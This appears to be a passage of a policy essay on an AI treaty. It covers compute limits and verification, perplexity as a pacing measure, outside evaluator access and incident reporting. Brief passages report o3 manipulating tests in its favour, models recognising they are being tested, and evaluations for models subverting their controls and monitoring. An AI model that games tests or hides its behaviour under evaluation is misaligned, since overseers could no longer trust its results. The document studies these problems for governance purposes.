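Westover and Sheffield (2026) faced a similar problem in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* while considering a different kind of limit: how much compute a company may use to improve AI. They wanted a definition that experts would apply consistently and that companies couldn't escape by relabelling their work. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both requirements, but it would restrict safety research. They settled on a narrower definition, accepting that it would count some harmless work so that it would be less likely to miss work that speeds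 up AI.

### Which checks could start now

Baker and colleagues describe six "layers" of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. Three layers rely on people and three on hardware. The table also includes two methods from Scher and Thiergart, physical inspections and bandwidth limits.

| Method | How it works | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Ready if governments grant access |
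| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Nearly ready, but useless if everyone involved is loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Nearly ready, but some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Each government gathers its own evidence | In use, but other countries can't easily check the findings |
| Bandwidth limits | Equipment restricts the data flowing between groups of chips, so they can serve users but can't efficiently train together | Needs minor changes to existing technology, plus access |
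| Network taps | Devices intercept data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | Needs research, though some versions could fit existing chips |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar devices help show whether declared work accounts for all the computing | Needs research and secure computers that both sides trust |
| Security features in chips | Chips record their own activity for confidential analysis | Basic versions are common, but strong ones have unsolved problems and may require new chips |

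Baker and colleagues think each of the six layers could eventually verify compliance by itself, so a country that defeated one would still face the others. For now, they expect the layers that rely on people to provide some assurance with little preparation. But they think a determined state could probably get around the hardware layers until researchers make substantial progress.

Scher and Thiergart reach a similar conclusion. Most of the methods they studied need years of research and development, but they think governments could verify many agreements soon because inspectors with enough access can often do without the technology. They are fairly optimistic about a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and can save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and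 then add it to existing chips.

Chinese and Western researchers have begun working on these questions together. Shih and colleagues discuss "oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification" as three complementary approaches. Oversight would presumably include interviews and inspections, proof would include rerunning part of a declared training run, and infrastructure would include monitoring devices. Shih and colleagues conclude that the methods vary in maturity and that the two countries need to develop them in ways both can trust. A device that only American engineers had examined would probably not satisfy China, even if it worked well.

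The compute limit in the treaty also determines how thorough inspections have to be. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre's operator shows how its chips were used and argues that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, and inspectors can account for 97% of their time over 30 days. The remaining 3% is enough for about 8 × 10²² operations, far below the 10²⁴ limit. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, the same 3% would allow almost 8 × 10²⁴ operations, enough for seven prohibited runs. To rule out even one, inspectors would have to account for about 99.6% of the chips' time.

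If drafters choose a limit before considering verification, they may pick one that inspectors can't check in the largest data centres. Bandwidth limits could help, because chips that can't exchange enough data to train a model together don't have to be tracked as closely. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside.

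Drafters can reasonably leave the design of secure chips and network taps for later, since nobody could specify them well today. Postponing chip registers, inspections or whistleblower protection is much harder to justify, because the main obstacle to these is political.

But governments have a serious reason to resist inspections. Baker and colleagues warn that careless verification could expose sensitive information, the same concern Chatham House attributed to China. Better technology might let inspectors check a training run without learning a developer's secrets, so a government could sincerely say that it would accept verification in three years but not now. Until then, the treaty would have to protect everyone else, for instance by letting inspectors count chips and watch them enter or leave a building without examining what the chips compute.

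### The dispute over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed measuring AI progress by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. To calculate it, researchers give a model text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigned to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. Log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is

−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

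where N is the number of pieces and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of 25% would score 1.39. One that gave each a probability of 50% would score 0.69, so lower is better.

OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies use this measure to set common limits, and promise not to cross each one until they are better at understanding and monitoring AI. On OpenAI's test, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

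Developers may soon reach that range. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the scores for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. At the newer rate, a developer would get from 0.76 to Pachocki's range in about five or six months, compared with roughly three years at the older rate.

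On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models were doing. But Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. As a treaty clause, the proposal would leave the threshold blank and include nothing on verification or enforcement.

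Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and gave Anthropic's own loss figures. Kaplan called loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit, which oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, lists. Loss doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, developers can change the score through how they train and test a model, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

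The OpenAI models in Kaplan's comparison show how much loss can miss. A higher capability score means a more capable model.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A rule that no model could have a loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed the considerably more capable o3. The same problem appears on a smaller scale with Anthropic's models. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but capability scores of 130, 133 and 140.

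In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as they did for the best of these models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If leading companies' private models behave similarly, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov wasn't sure that they do, especially since companies under a limit would put more effort into everything the limit didn't cover.

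Developers could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero. Its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, so it passes a test meant to stop it. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones would be harder to judge. A company might have a legitimate reason to change how it divides words into pieces, or to train a model to predict several pieces at once, and either change could affect the model's score.

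They still favour the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. They think egregious cheating would probably come to light and that companies could improve the standard over time. They also think a third party could fairly easily make a shared test. OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own code, so without a shared test an observer can compare how fast each company's loss is falling but not the loss figures themselves.

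One clear advantage of a perplexity limit over a compute limit is that it doesn't loosen when developers find a more efficient way to pretrain a model. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered perplexity "directionally much better than just compute."

Under either limit, though, researchers could keep finding better algorithms without using them in a full training run. Larsen and colleagues call this stored-up progress an overhang. A company that broke the limit, or a spy who stole the research, could advance very quickly. A state could similarly obey a treaty's limit for years and still be ready to leap ahead on the day it withdrew.

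Kaplan would combine several measures, including a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* tracks how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and where its compute goes. These measures are closer than perplexity to what people fear about advanced AI, but they depend heavily on a company's internal records, so a foreign government would find them harder to check than chip counts.

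Perplexity is therefore a poor choice as the only limit in a treaty, but it could be useful for triggering a review. The treaty could require the parties to review their compute limit within 30 days of a model reaching an agreed score on a shared test. Developers would gain less by manipulating a score that only triggered a review, and the compute limit would still apply if they did.

### What a two-year delay would allow

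*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported for METR in November that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's tasks are mostly about software.

If governments signed a treaty with a blank threshold and took two years to fill it, time horizons would double

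24 / 3.6 ≈ 6.7

times, which is about a hundredfold increase. The best public models can now manage tasks of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder set. A hundred times that is about 2,700 hours, or 16 months of full-time work. The trend might slow down, and Kinniment and colleagues say that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so this is only a rough guide. But even the 120 days that the MIRI draft allows for registering chips would be long enough for slightly more than one doubling.

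Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. At METR's rate, a six-month lead corresponds to about a threefold difference in time horizon. If the leading American model could do 27-hour tasks, its Chinese rival could do tasks of about 8.5 hours. Two years later, if both improved at the same rate, their time horizons would be about 2,700 hours and 860 hours.

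The American lead would still be six months and roughly threefold. But it would matter much more if AI could take over most AI research at some point within that gap, because the first country to reach that point might widen its lead. An American government that expected this would have a reason to stall. A Chinese government would also have a reason to stall if it expected to close the gap by getting more chips or copying American methods. Both could be confident that delay would help them, in which case neither would hurry to fill in the blank.

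Delay can also be legitimate, because engineers need time to build monitoring devices. But Scher and Thiergart allow up to about two years for designing and testing the secure processor, and it would be a mistake to let models improve without limit while waiting for better verification. A provisional threshold checked by human inspectors would let the engineering continue in the meantime.

Some companies already impose short delays on themselves. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Such rules don't require anyone to agree on a measure of capability, but outsiders would need access to the company's records to know when the 14 days began.

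### Three drafts of one clause

The table shows three ways to write a training limit, with invented wording.

| Draft | What the treaty says | What happens if later talks fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | "No party shall permit a training run above 10²⁴ operations" | The limit stays but gets looser as algorithms improve |
| Blank | "No party shall permit a training run above the limit adopted by the council" | There is no limit |
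| Provisional number | "The limit is 10²⁴ operations until the technical body changes it" | The limit stays, and the technical body may still be able to change it |

A fixed number is the easiest to understand, and no government can weaken it through a committee sympathetic to it. But amending a treaty is slow. If an update took seven years, as it did for the Gothenburg Protocol, and algorithms kept improving at the rate Ho and others found, a limit on training compute would become more than a thousand times looser.

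Governments might find an agreement easier to sign if the threshold is left blank, and there is some honesty in doing so, since nobody knows the right number. Numerical targets seem to put governments off, as Bernauer and colleagues found for environmental treaties. But a council whose two members can each veto any number may never choose one. Inspectors also can't decide which data centres to watch, or how closely, without knowing how large a prohibited run would be.

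The provisional number is the best of the three, although much depends on who may revise it and in which direction. The European Union's AI Act already uses one. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can change that figure as algorithms and hardware improve. The United States and China share no equivalent body. Under the MIRI draft, even an emergency tightening lapses unless both countries agree to keep it, so either could, by refusing to vote for a lower limit, let the existing one become less effective as algorithms improve.

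Drafters could reverse this default by making the limit fall automatically. It might start at 10²⁴ and halve every eight months unless both governments voted to leave it unchanged. A government that wanted looser rules would then need its rival's agreement, but neither would have to act to preserve the original strictness. This resembles Harstad's solution to hold-up, in which strict limits stay in force until everyone agrees to relax them.

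But a falling limit would be harder to verify. After two years it would be 1.25 × 10²³, and inspectors at the data centre with 100,000 chips would have to account for about 99.95% of the chips' time each month. They would almost certainly need bandwidth limits or monitoring devices by then. The treaty could tie the schedule for lowering the limit to the schedule for improving verification, starting with human inspections and requiring stronger technology before the limit fell below what inspectors could check. If the devices were late, the large data centres could keep serving users under bandwidth limits but would lose permission to train models.

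The threshold should not take legal effect until chip registers and inspectors are in place, unless each side's own intelligence services can detect a prohibited training run. But the drafters can settle the initial threshold, the counting rule, the power to revise the threshold and the inspectors' right of entry in the original text, because none of these depends on a device that doesn't exist yet.

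## How much of an evaluation commitment can wait?

An evaluation commitment is a promise to test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, or to let others test them. It restricts developers less than a training limit does, because they can keep building during testing, so it should be easier to sign. It is also easier to make meaningless, since a company can run many tests without revealing anything important.

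The promise has six parts. The table gives an invented open-ended version of each, and something a developer could do without breaking it.

| Part | Open-ended wording | What a developer could still do |
|---|---|---|
| What evaluators test | "Serious risks" | Pick tests that the model already passes |
| When they test | "At appropriate stages" | Use the model internally for months, then test it just before release |
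| Who tests | "Qualified experts" | Use its own staff, or hire a firm that wants more of its business |
| Access | "Sufficient access" | Offer a few days with the finished model |
| Publication | Nothing | Keep a bad report secret |
| What follows a bad result | "Take the findings into account" | Read the report and release the model anyway |

Leaving the choice of tests open does the least damage, because tests go out of date quickly and good evaluators can replace them. Any level of ability that counts as dangerous still needs a provisional figure, for the same reasons a training limit does. Leaving the terms of access open does much more damage, because evaluators can't use better methods on systems they aren't allowed to examine.

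### What companies did with voluntary promises

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but did not settle the date or terms of access. By late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

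The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more specific. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds for intolerable risk. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The commitments therefore attached a consequence to a bad result, but each company set its own thresholds, chose its own tests and judged its own results. The only requirement on outside scrutiny was that companies explain how, "if at all", they involved governments, academics and the public.

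The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that more companies had joined by February 2025, bringing the total to 20. METR counted twelve with published frameworks that spring, and xAI had produced only a draft by the deadline. So requiring a definite product by a deadline got a majority of the companies to act, a better result than the Bletchley promise produced, but the others faced no penalty.

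Timing caused another dispute. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as "experimental" in March 2025 and published its first safety document on the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, but Google said it was keeping them. Nobody had the authority to decide who was right, or whether an "experimental" release counted as a release.

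Evaluators can also get access too late to use it well. METR said it had relatively little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in 2025, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR still noticed that o3 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour.

The best numbers on voluntary pledges come from a 2025 study by Jennifer Wang and others, which looked at an earlier set of pledges that companies made to the White House in 2023. They turned eight commitments into a detailed scoring guide and applied it to what 16 companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

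Those scores reflect what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent but undisclosed security would have scored badly. This makes the study weaker evidence of how companies behave. It is still a fair guide to what a government could learn about a rival's developers under an evaluation treaty without access rights, because the government would have to rely on their public statements, as Wang's team did.

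A company can also withdraw a consequence it imposed on itself. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained in October 2026 that Anthropic's revised safety policy had abandoned the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Calvin also objected that the company had written a second, weaker compliance framework with no binding provisions on internal use of its models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. There is a real problem behind that defence, since a company that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. An international agreement could remove much of the problem by binding rivals too, but only if it specifies what they must all do after a bad result.

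### What METR found at Anthropic

Outside review can be valuable even when the reviewer has no power over the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

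The October review dealt with misalignment, the danger that models pursue aims their developers didn't intend. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

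A safety conclusion based on limited capability goes out of date as AI improves. The review appeared about three months after the date it assessed, and METR estimates that AI time horizons double every 3.6 months. A treaty that required one evaluation per model, with no deadline for repeating it, could leave governments relying on a conclusion that was right when the evaluators reached it but no longer is. METR tried a different schedule for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessing AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a fixed month, whether or not a company was about to release anything.

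Models can also show signs of knowing that they are being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that this may be more common than the company believes.

Jurkovic and colleagues saw Anthropic's internal report but had no wider access to the company, and Anthropic could redact or veto their review. Anthropic did neither, and their conclusions did not change during its checks. METR's next assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), went much deeper but left the public with less evidence to examine. Although METR could state its main conclusions freely, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

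One difference between the public and private evidence has come out. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's internal report gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speedup and allowed that the true figure might be higher than two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public statement would have had little reason to suspect that the threshold might have been crossed.

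### Who controls the evaluator

In September 2026, Amodei called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman soon promised the same for OpenAI. The arrangements that followed differ in how much the evaluators can see and what they can publish.

| Arrangement | Access | The company's control over publication |
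|---|---|---|
| METR's October review of Anthropic | The internal risk report | Veto and unlimited redaction, neither of which it used |
| METR's November assessment of Anthropic | The internal report and extensive other private data | Redaction, but METR could disclose that it had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material |
| METR's team inside Anthropic | Similar to that of the company's own risk assessors | No veto, but redaction within set categories |
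| OpenAI's four assessors | A scope agreed with each | Redaction of confidential information, and requests for delay |

Anthropic announced the METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees have company equipment and desks. Anthropic defined the categories of sensitive information in advance, but it also decides what falls within them, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) points out. A company that applies its own categories can stretch them. Telling readers when information has been left out limits the damage, because they can at least judge how much of the conclusion they are taking on trust.

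Anthropic compared the team to the examiners who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to the industry, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. The last objection is the most serious for a treaty. A bank can't send its examiners home after a bad report, because the law gives them the right to be there.

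Funding raises a similar difficulty, because Anthropic is also paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture is already the biggest user of Anthropic's coding tool, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet.

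OpenAI's embedded assessment programme began on 16 November. The company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The protocols cover dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and conversations with employees, which is more procedure than most voluntary promises contain. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the assessors' access is narrower than Altman had promised. Transluce, for example, has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

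A company that has made both a vague commitment and a demanding one will naturally point to the vague one. OpenAI described the programme as fulfilling the agreement it had signed at the White House, which committed companies only to working with independent auditors or evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners and thought OpenAI might well have met that loose commitment, but concluded that it had not met Altman's more demanding one.

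Apollo's agreement looked broader. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months, looking for models that try to subvert their own or their successors' controls during training, testing and internal use. By 4 December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the work, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation.

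Whoever is right, the two sides disagreed about what the agreement covered within three weeks of signing it. Apollo had at least negotiated the right to explain the limits of its work publicly. Without that right, outsiders might have read its eventual report as a judgment on OpenAI's models in general.

The scope matters because it determines what a clean result is worth. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a serious hidden fault. Evaluators with broad access would find such a fault 80% of the time, those with narrow access would find it 20% of the time, and neither group raises false alarms. If evaluators with broad access find nothing, the chance of a fault falls to

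(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) ≈ 2%

With narrow access it falls only to

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8%

Both groups could truthfully report finding no problem. The second report would hardly change what a careful reader believed, but a government that wanted to reassure its rival could quote either report.

### Europe put the duties first

The European Union's AI Act imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models a year before the European Commission could enforce them. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce any serious risks they find. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, order a company to withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover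 or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale when the duties began.

Companies did respond during the year without enforcement. About two dozen, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, signed a code of practice that sets out how to meet the duties. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. It is hard to say how much their testing changed, because several had already published safety frameworks after Seoul. The companies also knew when the Commission would get its powers, so their response is evidence for deferring enforcement to a fixed date, but much weaker evidence for deferring it without setting one.

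By early December 2026, those powers were only four months old, too new to judge by the fines they produce. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the Commission took almost two years to fine the social network X after opening a case against it.

Most of the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were also due to apply on a fixed date, 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. It also postponed the rules for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. The main argument for the delay was that companies needed technical standards in order to comply, and those standards were late.

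A date in a legal text is better than a promise to discuss the matter, but the lawmakers who set the date can move it. The Act's duties that depended on unfinished standards were delayed. Its duties for general-purpose models were less exposed to this risk, because companies could start with a code of practice while the formal standards were unfinished. An AI treaty that required evaluations "in accordance with standards to be adopted" would risk the same delay, and a government that disliked the evaluations could cause it by slowing the work on standards.

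### Should shared practice or access come first?

There is a reasonable case for waiting. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of verifying and auditing safety claims puts "the cart before the horse" because companies' claims are too vague to confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A company can report good scores on an alignment test, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made the model safer or only taught it to pass the test. Cotra wants binding standards eventually, including international ones, but thinks investigators first have to produce far more evidence and publish it in enough detail for other scientists to reach their own conclusions.

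*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes many open questions about the science of evaluation and the evaluators' independence. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, has said that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, and that repeating a test may require the model's weights. She also noted that a weaker model with better supporting software can outperform a stronger one. If American and Chinese evaluators each tested their own country's models in their own way, neither government would learn much by comparing the scores. Binding pass marks would make this worse by giving both sides a reason to defend whichever test their developers did well on.

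The opposing argument is that companies and governments are less willing to give access than any other part of the commitment, so drafters should get it while they can. The record since Bletchley supports this. Developers were slow to provide the access they had promised in 2023, and OpenAI and Apollo are now arguing over access they agreed on in November. A government would have stronger reasons than a company to back out, because foreign evaluators might learn about its military plans as well as its trade secrets. As with other inspections, governments will probably offer less once a crisis has passed.

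The two arguments conflict much less than they seem to. Cotra asks governments to hold off on standards, and the evidence needed to write good ones is mostly inside the companies. Until recently, outsiders usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the 2026 Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that a misaligned model could do serious harm inside a company long before the public could use it. Researchers who wait for shared methods before asking for access may therefore develop methods for the wrong stage.

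The first text should leave open the tests, the pass marks and the rules for accrediting evaluators. A technical body can develop these, with help from the planned US-China exchange on testing if it produces anything. The text should fix when evaluators get access and what they may see. Access should start during training and continue while the developer uses the model internally. The text can grant evaluators the same access as the developer's own risk assessment staff instead of listing every record. This standard is usable because anyone can compare the evaluators' access with the staff's.

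The treaty can partly settle who does the testing. Neither the United States nor China is likely to admit the other's evaluators to its leading laboratories soon, so each country's own teams may have to do most of the early work. The treaty should at least stop developers from choosing their evaluators alone or dismissing them for what they find, and governments should pay the evaluators. Each country would still judge its own companies, which is also a weakness of the conditional treaty. Letting the other government question the evaluators about their methods would reduce this weakness somewhat, though evaluators loyal to their own country could still mislead foreign officials.

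Publication rules also belong in the first text. States will insist on some redaction, and they will be right to do so for information such as how to make a weapon. In return, evaluators should always be free to say that a developer removed something, roughly what kind of evidence it was, and whether their conclusions depend on it. Any delay in publication should have a maximum length. The treaty could also require developers to announce each evaluation when it begins, so that a missing report would be a warning sign.

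The consequence of a bad result is harder to specify, because nobody can yet define a bad result well enough to attach a severe penalty to it. Drafters could start with a temporary hold. If the evaluators reported a serious concern in writing, the developer could not release the model or extend its internal use for 30 days, and would have to respond to the concern within that time. The hold would then lapse unless the treaty's technical body extended it. Evaluators will sometimes be wrong, and a month's delay could cost a company a great deal of money, but it would not end the project.

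The same hold should apply if evaluators report that they couldn't reach a conclusion because the developer restricted their access. Otherwise a developer with something to hide could avoid the hold by restricting access.

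## Do incident-reporting duties work without enforcement?

An incident obligation is a duty to report serious AI failures or misuse to another government or to an international body. It applies after something has gone wrong and doesn't stop anyone from building a model, so governments have less to disagree about than they would with a limit on training. Governments already have similar duties to report nuclear accidents and epidemics, with no sanctions for breaking them. Both duties have produced useful warnings but have worked worst when a government expected to be blamed.

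### The treaty that followed Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government announced nothing until the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months later, at a special session of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It took effect 31 days after its adoption.

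In January 1985 the IAEA published voluntary guidelines on which radioactive releases to report across borders and what information to share. Government experts used them as a basis for the convention and finished a text in about four weeks. This is better evidence for preparing drafts early than the Kigali Amendment is, although the guidelines mostly covered practical matters. They didn't settle whether governments had to report accidents involving nuclear weapons, and the convention leaves that voluntary.

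Under the convention, a government must notify other states "forthwith" of an accident that could send a significant amount of radiation across their borders. It must give the time, place and nature of the accident, then supply any other information that would help its neighbours protect people. Each party also names a contact point that is available around the clock.

The convention sets no deadline in hours and doesn't define a significant release. It has no inspectors or penalties. A dispute can go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins, as the United States and China did.

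The provisional application clause mainly helps countries with slow legislatures, since the convention needed only three countries' consent to enter into force. The United States, for example, didn't ratify until 1988.

The record since then is mixed. In 2008 Slovenia alerted other European governments within hours to a coolant leak at its Krško plant, even though no radiation had escaped. The alert caused some confusion because officials had first sent Austria a form marked as an exercise. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Japan sent the IAEA information from the first day, but South Korea complained that it had received no warning before the plant's operator released contaminated water into the sea. Japan replied that the release was too small to break any international rule.

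The clearest failure came in 2017, when monitoring stations across Europe detected a radioactive form of ruthenium. The IAEA asked governments whether they had had an accident, and none reported one. Olivier Masson and others later traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak plant, but Russia denied that Mayak was the source. The undefined reporting threshold protected Russia as much as the lack of penalties did. The amounts that reached other countries were harmless, so Russia might not have owed anyone a report even if it was responsible.

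### Twenty-four hours to report an outbreak

The International Health Regulations, which governments revised in 2005 after the SARS epidemic, are more exact. A government has 48 hours to assess an unusual outbreak. If the outbreak might become an international emergency, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment.

Officials decide whether to report an outbreak by asking whether it is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread abroad, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, they must report it. They must always report a few diseases, including smallpox.

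The WHO can also act on news stories and other unofficial reports. It asks the government to confirm them, and the government has 24 hours to give a first reply. A country therefore can't keep the WHO from considering an outbreak just by staying silent.

This second route worked at the start of COVID-19. On 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China noticed a public statement by Wuhan's health authorities about cases of pneumonia. The WHO asked for details the next day, and China answered on 3 January. But although Chinese laboratories had worked out the virus's genome by early January, it wasn't public until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai published it without official permission. Chinese officials didn't confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. The regulations got the WHO an early alert, but they couldn't make a reluctant government share the facts that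 other countries needed most.

South Africa, by contrast, promptly reported the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had banned travellers from southern Africa. Its foreign ministry complained that the country was being punished for its skill in detecting variants. Under the International Health Regulations, governments must avoid unnecessary restrictions on travel, but nobody enforces that rule either. Enforcing it would have protected South Africa after it reported the variant.

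In 2022 the United States proposed tighter deadlines and a compliance committee. In 2024 governments adopted amendments that created a committee to help countries carry out the regulations, but gave it no power to punish them. The amendments took effect in September 2025, after the United States had rejected them. Governments still haven't attached a penalty to the duty to report, nearly two decades after it began and after a pandemic that killed millions of people.

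### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but didn't formalise it, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. They kept chip export controls out of the talks, and China didn't immediately say whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Both governments announced an agreement within a week.

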